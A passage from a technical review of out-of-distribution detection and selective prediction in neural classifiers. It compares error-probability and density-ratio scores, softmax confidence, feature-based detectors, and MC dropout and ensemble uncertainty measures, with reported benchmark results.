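| Input | Class probabilities | Error probability e | Density ratio g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 100 |
| C | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Input A is ambiguous but familiar, like a smudged digit. Input B clearly looks like one class but is a hundred times as common among outliers as among in-distribution inputs. Input C is unambiguous and familiar.

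The error probability separates A from B and C but gives B and C the same score, while the density ratio separates B from A and C but gives A and C the same score. Each score is exactly right for its own task, so estimating it more accurately would not remove the tie.

Paplhám and colleagues built a larger example, a regression problem with a single input variable, in which they could compute every ideal score exactly. Labels are noisy in one region, and training points are scarce in another. They used each ideal score to select 20% of the inputs, then compared the selections for OOD detection and selective prediction, where a system declines to predict when its expected error is high. Of all the inputs in either selection, at most 1% were in both. Because they designed the problem to keep the regions apart, this result doesn't show how much the ideal scores usually differ.

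### Unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right

Whether a system should reject B depends on what the outliers are. If they belong to new classes, the classifier is wrong about all of them. If they are members of the known classes photographed in unusual light, the class probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) may still hold, in which case rejecting B would throw away a prediction that is 99% likely to be right.

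*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with CIFAR-10 test images brightened to different degrees. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. No factor marks the point where the images become OOD, and even at a factor of 4 the network was right more than a third of the time.

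They argue that a runtime monitor, a component that blocks unsafe predictions while a system is in use, should detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. In their view, researchers adopted OOD detection as a proxy for finding errors, and have little reason to keep it when they can count errors directly on labelled test data. Jaeger and colleagues' argument about apes and bears is similar.

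We can use the accuracies at brightness factors 1 and 3 to calculate how many of the network's errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. Given CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 10,000 copies brightened by a factor of 3, the detector would reject all the copies, including 5,520 that the network classified correctly. It would accept all the originals, including 630 that the network got wrong, and so miss about 12% of the network's 5,110 errors.

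Guérin and colleagues simulated such perfect detectors for 27 OOD sets and two network designs. When the OOD inputs came from new classes, the detector never rejected a correct prediction, but in most cases it missed more than 7% of the errors. That share depends on the fraction of test inputs that are OOD. At 93.7% accuracy on ID inputs, a perfect detector of new classes misses 6% of all errors if half the inputs are OOD, and 36% if a tenth are.

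They also compared six real monitors across the same 54 combinations and found that the monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at catching OOD inputs. For example, a monitor that draws boxes around the training features caught the largest share of errors but did not have a similar lead on OOD inputs.

This is a strong argument if the purpose is to prevent errors, but the density ratio still matters. To catch errors on new classes, a monitor has to recognise inputs from those classes, and the ID error probability doesn't help with an input like B. Counting errors also treats a lucky guess on an unrecognisable image as a safe prediction.

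### Rejecting both kinds at once

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the best rule for a system that should reject both likely mistakes and OOD inputs, in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They assign a cost of c_in to rejecting an ID input, c_out to accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out to accepting an ID input that the classifier gets wrong. At a given x, the two choices then cost

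accept: (1 − c_in − c_out) p_in(x) e(x) + c_out p_out(x)

reject: c_in p_in(x)

Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the system should reject when

(1 − c_in − c_out) e(x) + c_out g(x) > c_in

The classifier should always reject an input x if p_in(x) is zero. Setting c_out to zero removes the density ratio and leaves Chow's rule. Setting c_in + c_out to 1 removes the error probability and leaves the rule for OOD detection.

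With both costs at 0.2, the left side is 0.32 for A, 20.006 for B and 0.026 for C. The system therefore rejects A and B and accepts C, which neither score could achieve alone. The sum can also exceed the threshold when neither part does. An input with an error probability of 0.25 and a density ratio of 0.4 gets 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the system rejects it for being both somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unfamiliar.

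Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reached the same weighted sum from a slightly different goal, which requires the system to accept a minimum share of ID inputs. They tested it on ImageNet with several sets of OOD images. Their measure averages the error rate on accepted ID inputs with the share of OOD inputs accepted, then averages the result over all shares of ID inputs accepted. It is given in per cent, and lower is better.

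| OOD images | MSP alone | Density ratio alone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| NINCO | 13.6 | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| Textures | 12.2 | 11.8 | 4.5 |

The sum did far better than either part on all three sets. However, Franc and colleagues estimated the density ratio by training on up to half of the images in each OOD set, and acknowledge that a real system would not have such a sample. The experiment supports the form of the rule but doesn't show that a system can apply it without examples of the outliers.

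They also prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can learn to approximate the best rule from ID data alone, however much of it there is. The best rule depends on the kind of outliers the system will later meet, and ID data alone gives no information about that. Practical systems with two scores therefore rely on an assumption about the outliers or on a sample that contains outliers.

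### Why a classifier's own probabilities leave out new classes

Chow's rule would work for failure detection if the error probability covered the whole mixture of inputs that the system meets. Suppose half of these are ID and the other half belong to new classes, so that every prediction on an OOD input is wrong. The overall probability of error is then

(e(x) + g(x)) / (1 + g(x))

which is 55% for A, 99% for B and 10% for C. This single score puts all three inputs in a sensible order. But a classifier trained only on ID data learns e(x), and for B that is 1%.

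Narasimhan and colleagues explain the gap through renormalisation. Suppose the inputs are cats, dogs and members of one new class missing from the training data. One input has true probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for the new class, and another has 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide all the probability between those two, so even a perfect one would output (0.56, 0.44) for the first input and (0.90, 0.10) for the second. MSP is therefore much higher for the input that probably belongs to the new class.

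They also show that MSP sometimes carries no information about the new class. If the known classes are equally likely for every input, the classifier always gives them equal probabilities, whether the probability of the new class is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on MSP can separate the inputs.

### Matching the measure to the loss

Methods that compare several predictions can summarise them in many ways, so the same question arises for them. Hofman and colleagues derive a family of measures from the loss function used to score the predictions. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if the true class probabilities were known, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

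With log loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction and epistemic uncertainty is mutual information. With zero-one loss, which only counts mistakes, total uncertainty is one minus the MSP of the averaged prediction, and epistemic uncertainty reflects only disagreement about which class is most likely. If two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), both choose the first class, so their zero-one epistemic uncertainty is zero. Their mutual information is 0.09 bits because they differ in how confident they are.

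For selective prediction, the theory favours total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that the system is meant to minimize. Hofman and colleagues tested this with random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on two tabular datasets, one about forest cover and one about poker hands. On forest cover, the error rate averaged over all rejection levels was 20.4% with zero-one total uncertainty, 23.4% with entropy and 27.6% with mutual information. On poker hands, the figures were 15.6%, 17.1% and 22.4%.

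Mutual information was much better at detecting OOD inputs. The next table gives AUROCs in per cent for two of the epistemic measures, using networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-100, mutual information | CIFAR-100, zero-one | House numbers, mutual information | House numbers, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.9 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.0 | 76.2 | 87.2 | 77.6 |
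| Laplace approximation | 84.5 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 82.6 |

The zero-one measure is zero whenever all the networks predict the same class, so it cannot rank those inputs. Mutual information can still rank them by how much the networks' confidences differ.

The selective prediction tests used tabular data and random forests, so these results don't show a direct reversal on one set of models. The CIFAR-10 comparison includes only epistemic measures, so it doesn't show that mutual information beats MSP. Selective prediction has a proof of which measure is right, but there is no proof that mutual information is right for OOD detection, where the ideal is still the density ratio. Hofman and colleagues warn that mutual information's advantage may depend on the kind of shift.

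Paplhám and colleagues compared the tasks on the same CIFAR-10 networks. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images, and treated the distribution of each image's labels as its true class probabilities. This let them measure the regret of each prediction. They ranked fourteen methods, including dropout and ensembles, by how well their epistemic scores performed on each task.

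Under log loss, the ranking of the fourteen methods for finding regret had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking for selective prediction, but only 0.18 with the ranking for near-OOD detection and 0.04 for far-OOD detection. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the low correlations, since the regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93. The size of the disagreement depends on the setting. Under two other losses, the correlation between regret and OOD detection on CIFAR-10H was between 0.22 and 0.53, and on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age it was 0.64 for near-OOD inputs and 0.47 for far-OOD ones. With only fourteen methods, these correlations are also imprecise.

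### When one score can serve both tasks

The error probability is also an ideal OOD score if the density ratio always rises with it, because both scores then rank inputs in the same order. In that case, the more ambiguous an input is between the known classes, the more likely it is to be an outlier.

In the three-input example, let A and C be ID inputs and B an outlier. B has a lower error probability than A and the same error probability as C, so the AUROC for OOD detection is 25%, counting a tie as half. If B had class probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) instead, it would score above C but only tie with A, and the AUROC would be 75%. One score therefore works well for both tasks only if outliers are ambiguous and most ID inputs are not, which is more likely when the classes are easy to tell apart.

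Some early results from Hendrycks and Gimpel fit this pattern. MSP worked well on scene photographs, where their CIFAR-10 network had fairly low confidence. It worked poorly on weblog text, where their part-of-speech tagger's confidence stayed high because a clear noun is still easy to identify in a weblog.

The condition is hard to check in advance for new classes. Where the ID density is zero, the true probabilities of the known classes are undefined, and the training data do not determine what the network should output.

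## Experiments that trace overconfidence inside the network

The training data do not determine a classifier's output on new classes, but that output is far from random. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that softmax confidence detects OOD images with AUROCs of roughly 75% to 99% on common benchmarks. Methods designed to measure epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. The softmax was not designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so Pearce and colleagues investigated why it works and where in the network it fails.

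### Why softmax confidence works

Softmax confidence flags an OOD input if its final-layer features h lie closer to a decision boundary, where two classes tie, than the features of nearly all training inputs. Pearce and colleagues argue that the arrangement of the class weight vectors and the filtering by earlier layers both make this more likely.

Training tends to spread the weight vectors w_k evenly. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as equally common classes, the training loss is lowest when all the vectors have the same length, the offsets b_k are zero and every pair of vectors forms the same angle. The vectors then cancel out when added together. For K vectors of length 1, the squared length of the sum is K + K(K − 1) cos θ, and setting this to zero gives

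cos θ = −1 / (K − 1)

With three classes, the cosine is −0.5, so the vectors are 120° apart. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, but when there were many classes, the vectors for related ones, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

To test whether the arrangement of weight vectors matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed these vectors in several configurations in a small network and trained the other layers on three kinds of digit. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the versions with evenly spread or learned vectors had high AUROCs for distinguishing the digits from Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing.

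The effect of the earlier layers is easier to see if we leave out the small offset and write the logit as

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between h and w_k. The length of h works like an inverse temperature, so halving it has the same effect as doubling T. The cosine measures how closely the pattern of active features matches class k.

Units in a convolutional network respond most strongly to image patches that match their weights, and training adapts these weights to features that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, which makes h shorter, or has them in an unusual combination, which turns h away from every weight vector. Pearce and colleagues found that both the length of h and its largest cosine with a weight vector tended to be lower for OOD images. The following table shows how these changes affect the confidence with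 three evenly spread weight vectors of length 1.

| Final-layer features | Length of h | Cosines | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training input | 6 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.9998 |
| Same direction, weaker | 2 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.91 |
| Halfway between two classes | 6 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.50 |
| Same direction, stronger | 10 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.9999994 |

The weaker and in-between features get lower confidence than the training input. The stronger ones get higher confidence, as in the ReLU theorem.

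If the weight vectors are not evenly spread, turning h away from the nearest one can increase confidence. Pearce and colleagues give an example with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Moving h from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.44) lowers the largest cosine from 1 to 0.90 but raises confidence from 66.5% to 70.0%, because h also turns away from (0, 1).

They also tested the filtering on random images. They trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each class were noisy but contained strokes that looked like those of the digit. In another experiment, adding convolutional layers kept improving OOD detection between digits and clothing after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that deeper networks filter more strongly.

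Pearce and colleagues think the usual two-dimensional illustrations of overconfidence are misleading because a network with two input numbers has hardly any features to extract. The obvious way to create an outlier in these illustrations is to scale up a training point, which lengthens h, but an unfamiliar photograph is not a scaled-up training photograph.

### Dividing up the shortfall

To find out where detection fails, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. They compared three scores: softmax entropy, the same entropy with all logits divided by 10 (which prevents confidences from rounding to exactly 1 and tying), and the density of h under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features.

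They attributed any gain from dividing the logits to this rounding, which they call saturation, and the further gain from using density to the softmax layer. That layer can give high confidence to features far outside the training clusters and cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. They attributed the remaining shortfall from 100% to feature overlap. Saturation caused no loss in these networks. The table gives AUROCs in per cent and the estimated losses in percentage points.

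| Training data | Entropy | Feature density | Lost in softmax layer | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table has two errors. The overlap for CIFAR-10 is printed as 0.7 but should be 10.7, since 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and the mean of 7.4 is correct only with that value. The caption also lists saturation as the main cause of failure, but saturation is 0.0 in the table, and the paper's text attributes the failure to overlap.

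The conclusion that overlap matters more than the softmax layer depends heavily on CIFAR-100. Without that dataset, the mean loss is 4.7 points in the softmax layer and 4.9 points from overlap. For the two simplest datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most of the loss occurs in the softmax layer.

The split also assumes that no score computed from h could beat the density score. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they need a good density estimate, and they tuned the mixture extensively, using the OOD detection results themselves. But even the exact ID density is generally not the best score. The best is the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this with ID inputs drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.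 The ID density is the same at −2 and 2, though an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. The AUROC works out at 85.5% for the ID density and 92.1% for the density ratio. The method of Pearce and colleagues would therefore attribute 14.5 points to overlap, when overlap accounts for only 7.9.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they gradually replaced the Gaussians' fitted spread with an equal spread in all directions, the mixture described the ID features less well but detected OOD images better. The 7.4 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on the loss from overlap, and the 4.2 points as a lower limit on the loss in the softmax layer.

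The features of out-of-distribution inputs can overlap with those of a training class. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and showed it handwritten digits. The digits consistently produced the features of ankle boots, and the network classified them as boots with high confidence.

Pre-training appeared to remove nearly all of the shortfall. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet-B1 image network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further on satellite images, tumour tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves. With the other four datasets as OOD inputs, the mean AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for feature density, after rounding. But these datasets look very different from one another, so the test covers only far-OOD inputs. ImageNet also contains many photographs of dogs and cats, so the pets were not entirely new to the network.

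### Missing familiar features

Building on the finding that unfamiliar images produce weaker features, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that scores based on logits mainly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on cars and trucks may have units that respond to wheels and windscreens. A photograph of a dog contains neither, so the logits for both classes should be low even if no unit responds to fur.

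Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many final-layer features had an activation of at least 1. Images of the training classes had about ten such features on average, compared with six for images of the other four classes.

They tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, and used seven other kinds as new classes. In photographs of the known classes, they blurred the object but not its surroundings. They called a feature a presence feature if the blurring lowered its activation and an absence feature if the blurring raised it. Features of either kind could have a positive or negative weight for the predicted class, which gives four types.

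For the new image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights lowered that logit by 6.23 relative to their average contribution for known images. Absence features with negative weights lowered it by 1.11, and the other two types by 0.18 together. Across all 857 images of new classes, presence features with positive weights explained nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit. The blurring left each object's outline intact, so the experiment may have missed features that respond to shape.

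The hypothesis also predicts that unfamiliar objects go undetected when they have familiar features. Among images of unfamiliar objects, those with the highest maximum logits activated the familiar features even more than known images usually do. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a new class that closely resembles a known one gets high confidence because it has the same features.

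A detector of this kind can also miss something new, such as a scratch on an otherwise normal product, if the familiar features are still present. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, therefore added a score for how much of the image the network's computation leaves unexplained. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks. The overall gain was smaller, with an average AUROC of 94.6% across eight benchmarks, compared with 93.9% for the best earlier method.

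Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, offer an explanation for why new features have little effect on logits. To compute a class's logit, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Many of a class's weights are close to zero, because features that identify other classes are irrelevant to it. An unfamiliar input may strongly activate these features, but the small weights attenuate their contribution to the logit. They call this the attenuation hypothesis, and conclude that a detector should use the features both before and after the multiplication.

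In the three-class example, suppose an input has the same features as the typical training input plus a component of length 8 at right angles to all three weight vectors. The length of h grows from 6 to 10, but the logits and the MSP do not change. A score computed directly from h could detect the difference.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class in a large vision transformer. They compared 40 images of the class with the 40 unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The maximum logit averaged 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones. Their score, COSTARR, compares an image's features, both before and after weighting, with the class averages and multiplies the result by a rescaled logit. It averaged 0.65 and 0.37, respectively.

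They also tested each part separately. They measured the share of known inputs that a system both accepts and classifies correctly, averaged over all rates of accepting unknown inputs. The results below use NINCO, a set of OOD images checked for overlap with ImageNet's classes.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
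| Unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Both, multiplied by the logit | 0.699 | 0.812 |

The unweighted features improve on MSP in both networks, which supports the idea that the logits lose useful information. The evidence that a detector needs both sets of features is weaker, since adding the weighted features gained less than one point in the ResNet-50 and made no visible difference in the transformer.

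The attenuation hypothesis is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, but *COSTARR* disputes that unfamiliar inputs always have weaker features. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an earlier detector that works because unknown inputs have longer feature vectors in some networks, and they see no consistent pattern. Shorter vectors, which both Pearce and colleagues and Dietterich and Guyer observed, may therefore be common but not universal.

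Training a network to strengthen the pattern can also reduce its accuracy. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, examined training methods that shorten h for sample outliers. These methods did well on small benchmarks, but on ImageNet they also shortened h for known classes that resembled the outliers, and accuracy on those classes fell.

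### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is unsuited to OOD detection. Their main example is a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently choose one of them. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend on h only through (w_1 − w_2) · h, so only the component of h along one direction in feature space affects the confidence.

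They present the airplane as a thought experiment. Their closest test used a small network trained on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks. The network confidently classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

In another test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats' features. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from h to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training features vary in each direction. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. Nothing in training had pushed the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs.

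Both examples have very few classes, but Li and colleagues found similar problems in ImageNet classifiers. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD sets, and all the logit-based scores were close to chance on a category of striped textures. The opposite problem occurred with ID photographs that show objects from several ImageNet classes. These have high uncertainty for good reason, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 60%.

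One of their language tests is less convincing. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. MSP had an FPR95 of 95.6%. But these pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and the model's confidence may have been justified.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final-layer features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images. They treated the shortfall of its AUROC from 100% as the "irreducible" part of the error, which no feature-based method could avoid. They are right that feature overlap limits every feature-based score, as van den Bergh and colleagues also point out.

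The number itself is less certain, because a linear classifier can only separate features with a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. The error is also irreducible only for a fixed set of features, in this case those in the final layer of one network. Earlier layers or other networks may keep information that this layer discards. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, larger models with more pre-training had less of this error, but even the largest, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, had more than 5 points of it on the ImageNet-OOD benchmark.

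The linear classifier was trained on examples of the outliers, which practical detectors do not have. When Li and colleagues used such examples to choose the directions in feature space that best separated each OOD set from the ID data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The features contained useful information, but ID data alone was not enough to identify which directions to use, just as it is not enough to determine the density ratio.

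Li and colleagues also question whether epistemic uncertainty is the right quantity to use for OOD detection. With unlimited ID data, a model would become certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. They fitted a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, as Kristiadi and colleagues had done, for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching that of a single network. Every set of weights in this experiment used the same fixed features. Separately trained networks can learn different features, so the result does not carry over directly to deep ensembles.

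### Feature collapse and ambiguous digits

Another name for feature overlap is feature collapse. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tried to prevent it by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs:

K_L d(x_1, x_2) ≤ d(h(x_1), h(x_2)) ≤ K_U d(x_1, x_2)

The lower limit keeps different inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper limit keeps small changes to an input from having large effects. Mukhoti and colleagues encouraged both by using residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which restricts how much a layer can stretch its input. After training, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the features. They used the resulting density to detect OOD inputs and softmax entropy to measure ambiguity.

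On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and 97.7% for the entropy of an ensemble of five. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the figures were 91.3%, 89.4% and 92.1%, respectively. One network with a density model performed about as well as five networks. On ImageNet-O, a harder set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the method raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 50.7% to only 59.4%.

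Mukhoti and colleagues also built a dataset, Dirty-MNIST, that shows why softmax entropy can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. It combines ordinary digits with artificial ones that could reasonably have more than one label. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but pictures of clothing had entropies across the whole range. Feature density separated the clothing from both kinds of digit in the regularised ResNet-18. In two older designs without residual connections, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

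Researchers have described softmax entropy on OOD inputs as arbitrary, because networks trained on the same data can give the same unfamiliar input high, low or intermediate entropy. In a problem with one input variable, five networks all had high entropy where the classes were ambiguous, but their entropies varied widely in a gap between the training points.

It follows from the definition of mutual information that at least one network in an ensemble must be more certain about an unfamiliar input than an ambiguous one if the averaged predictions have the same entropy but the unfamiliar input has higher mutual information. For example, suppose the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.8 bits for both inputs, while the mutual information is 0.5 bits for the unfamiliar input and 0.1 bits for the ambiguous one. Subtracting the mutual information from the total entropy gives the average entropy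 of the individual networks. This is 0.3 bits for the unfamiliar input and 0.7 bits for the ambiguous one, so at least one network must be more certain about the unfamiliar input.

The proof applies only if the two totals are similar. Pearce and colleagues accept that individual networks vary more on OOD inputs, but they also expect average entropy to be higher on those inputs, because unfamiliar inputs tend to give weak or unusual features. If so, the total would usually be higher for an unfamiliar input than for a clear ID input, and a single network could rank the two correctly most of the time.

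They attribute most of the disagreement to strong wording and different test data. Even on Dirty-MNIST, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 84% for separating digits from images of clothing, which is well above chance and hard to reconcile with the word "arbitrary". Pearce and colleagues measured about 94% on ordinary MNIST, although with a different network. The comparison suggests that ambiguous training data lowered softmax entropy's AUROC by roughly ten points. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that feature density also beat softmax entropy in Pearce and colleagues' experiments, and it did on all five ResNet-18 datasets.

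Feature density has the opposite weakness. On Dirty-MNIST, clear and ambiguous digits had similar densities because the training set contained many of both. Density therefore could not identify the ambiguous digits, on which the network is most likely to be wrong, but softmax entropy could.

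## Tests of Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and frequency-based scores

In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, finding both the ambiguous digits and the clothing took two separate scores. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and deep ensembles could in principle find both kinds of input. The entropy of their averaged prediction should be high for ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, while mutual information should be high only for unfamiliar ones. In practice, mutual information can be high for an ordinary input near a decision boundary and zero for an unfamiliar one.

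### From several passes to a score

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, often half of those in a layer, so that no unit depends too heavily on another. Normally, all units stay on after training. MC dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, keeps the random switching after training and passes the same input through the network T times. Each pass uses a different selection of units and gives its own softmax probabilities p_1, …, p_T. The system averages these into p̄ and predicts the class with the highest average probability.

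It can then compute a score from the average alone or from the differences between passes:

predictive entropy = H(p̄)

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p_1) + … + H(p_T)] / T

A deep ensemble uses the same formulas, but its networks start from different random weights and can learn different features. The passes of MC dropout all use parts of one network, so it needs only one training run, but 30 passes take about 30 times as much computation as one.

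The next table applies both scores to three inputs in a two-class problem, with three passes each. Entropy and mutual information are in bits.

| Input | Probability of class 1 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, near a boundary | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 |

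For the first input, the three passes have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. Subtracting this average from the predictive entropy of 1 bit gives mutual information of 0.35 bits, or about 0.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The unfamiliar input has no mutual information because the passes agree, and its predictive entropy is the lowest of the three inputs. Feature overlap can produce this pattern, because if an unfamiliar image strongly activates the features of a training class, most random selections of units still lead to the same confident answer.

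### Why disagreement is highest near a boundary

The softmax function itself makes predictions vary more near a decision boundary. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2. A small change δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, but about 0.020 at p = 0.98.

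Suppose dropout shifts one class's logit lead over the other by −1, 0 and +1 in three passes. An input with an average lead of 0 gets probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 for that class, with mutual information of 0.107 bits. An input with an average lead of 4 gets 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, with mutual information of 0.009 bits. Dropout shifts both leads by the same amounts, but mutual information is about twelve times as high for the first input, which lies on the decision boundary.

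Disagreement can still reveal an unfamiliar input far from the boundary if its logits vary much more between passes. With shifts of −4, 0 and +4, the second input would get probabilities of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.9997, and its mutual information would rise to 0.29 bits. But ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't require the logits to vary more on them, and whether they do has to be tested.

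### Disagreement on errors and on unfamiliar images

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) used the same ensembles to test how well scores detect both errors and out-of-distribution inputs. They trained 100 networks of a standard 16-layer design on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They compared the ensemble's highest average probability, predictive entropy and mutual information as scores for finding errors.

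They measured error detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged. A random score has an area equal to the error rate, so only figures in the same row are comparable. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Error rate | Highest probability | Entropy | Mutual information |
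|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 | 43.9 | 41.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.3 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.6 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 71.8 |

Mutual information was the weakest score on all three datasets, though far better than chance. The order matches the theory of Hofman and colleagues, in which the highest average probability is the right score when all mistakes count equally. Mutual information leaves out the uncertainty that the networks share, so it is low for an image if all 100 networks split their probability evenly between the same classes, even though such an image is likely to be misclassified.

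The results for OOD detection were different. The next table gives AUROCs in per cent, with total uncertainty and mutual information computed from the same ensembles.

| Training data | OOD images | Single network | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs | 91.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
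| CIFAR-100 | Scene photographs | 75.6 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 70.5 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scene photographs | 67.5 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 78.8 |

Mutual information was ahead by 3.6 to 6.0 points in three of the six comparisons and behind by at most 0.4 points in the other three. On CIFAR-100, a different score clearly does better on each of the two tasks, even though the scores are computed from the same networks. Hofman and colleagues could not show this because their experiments were separate.

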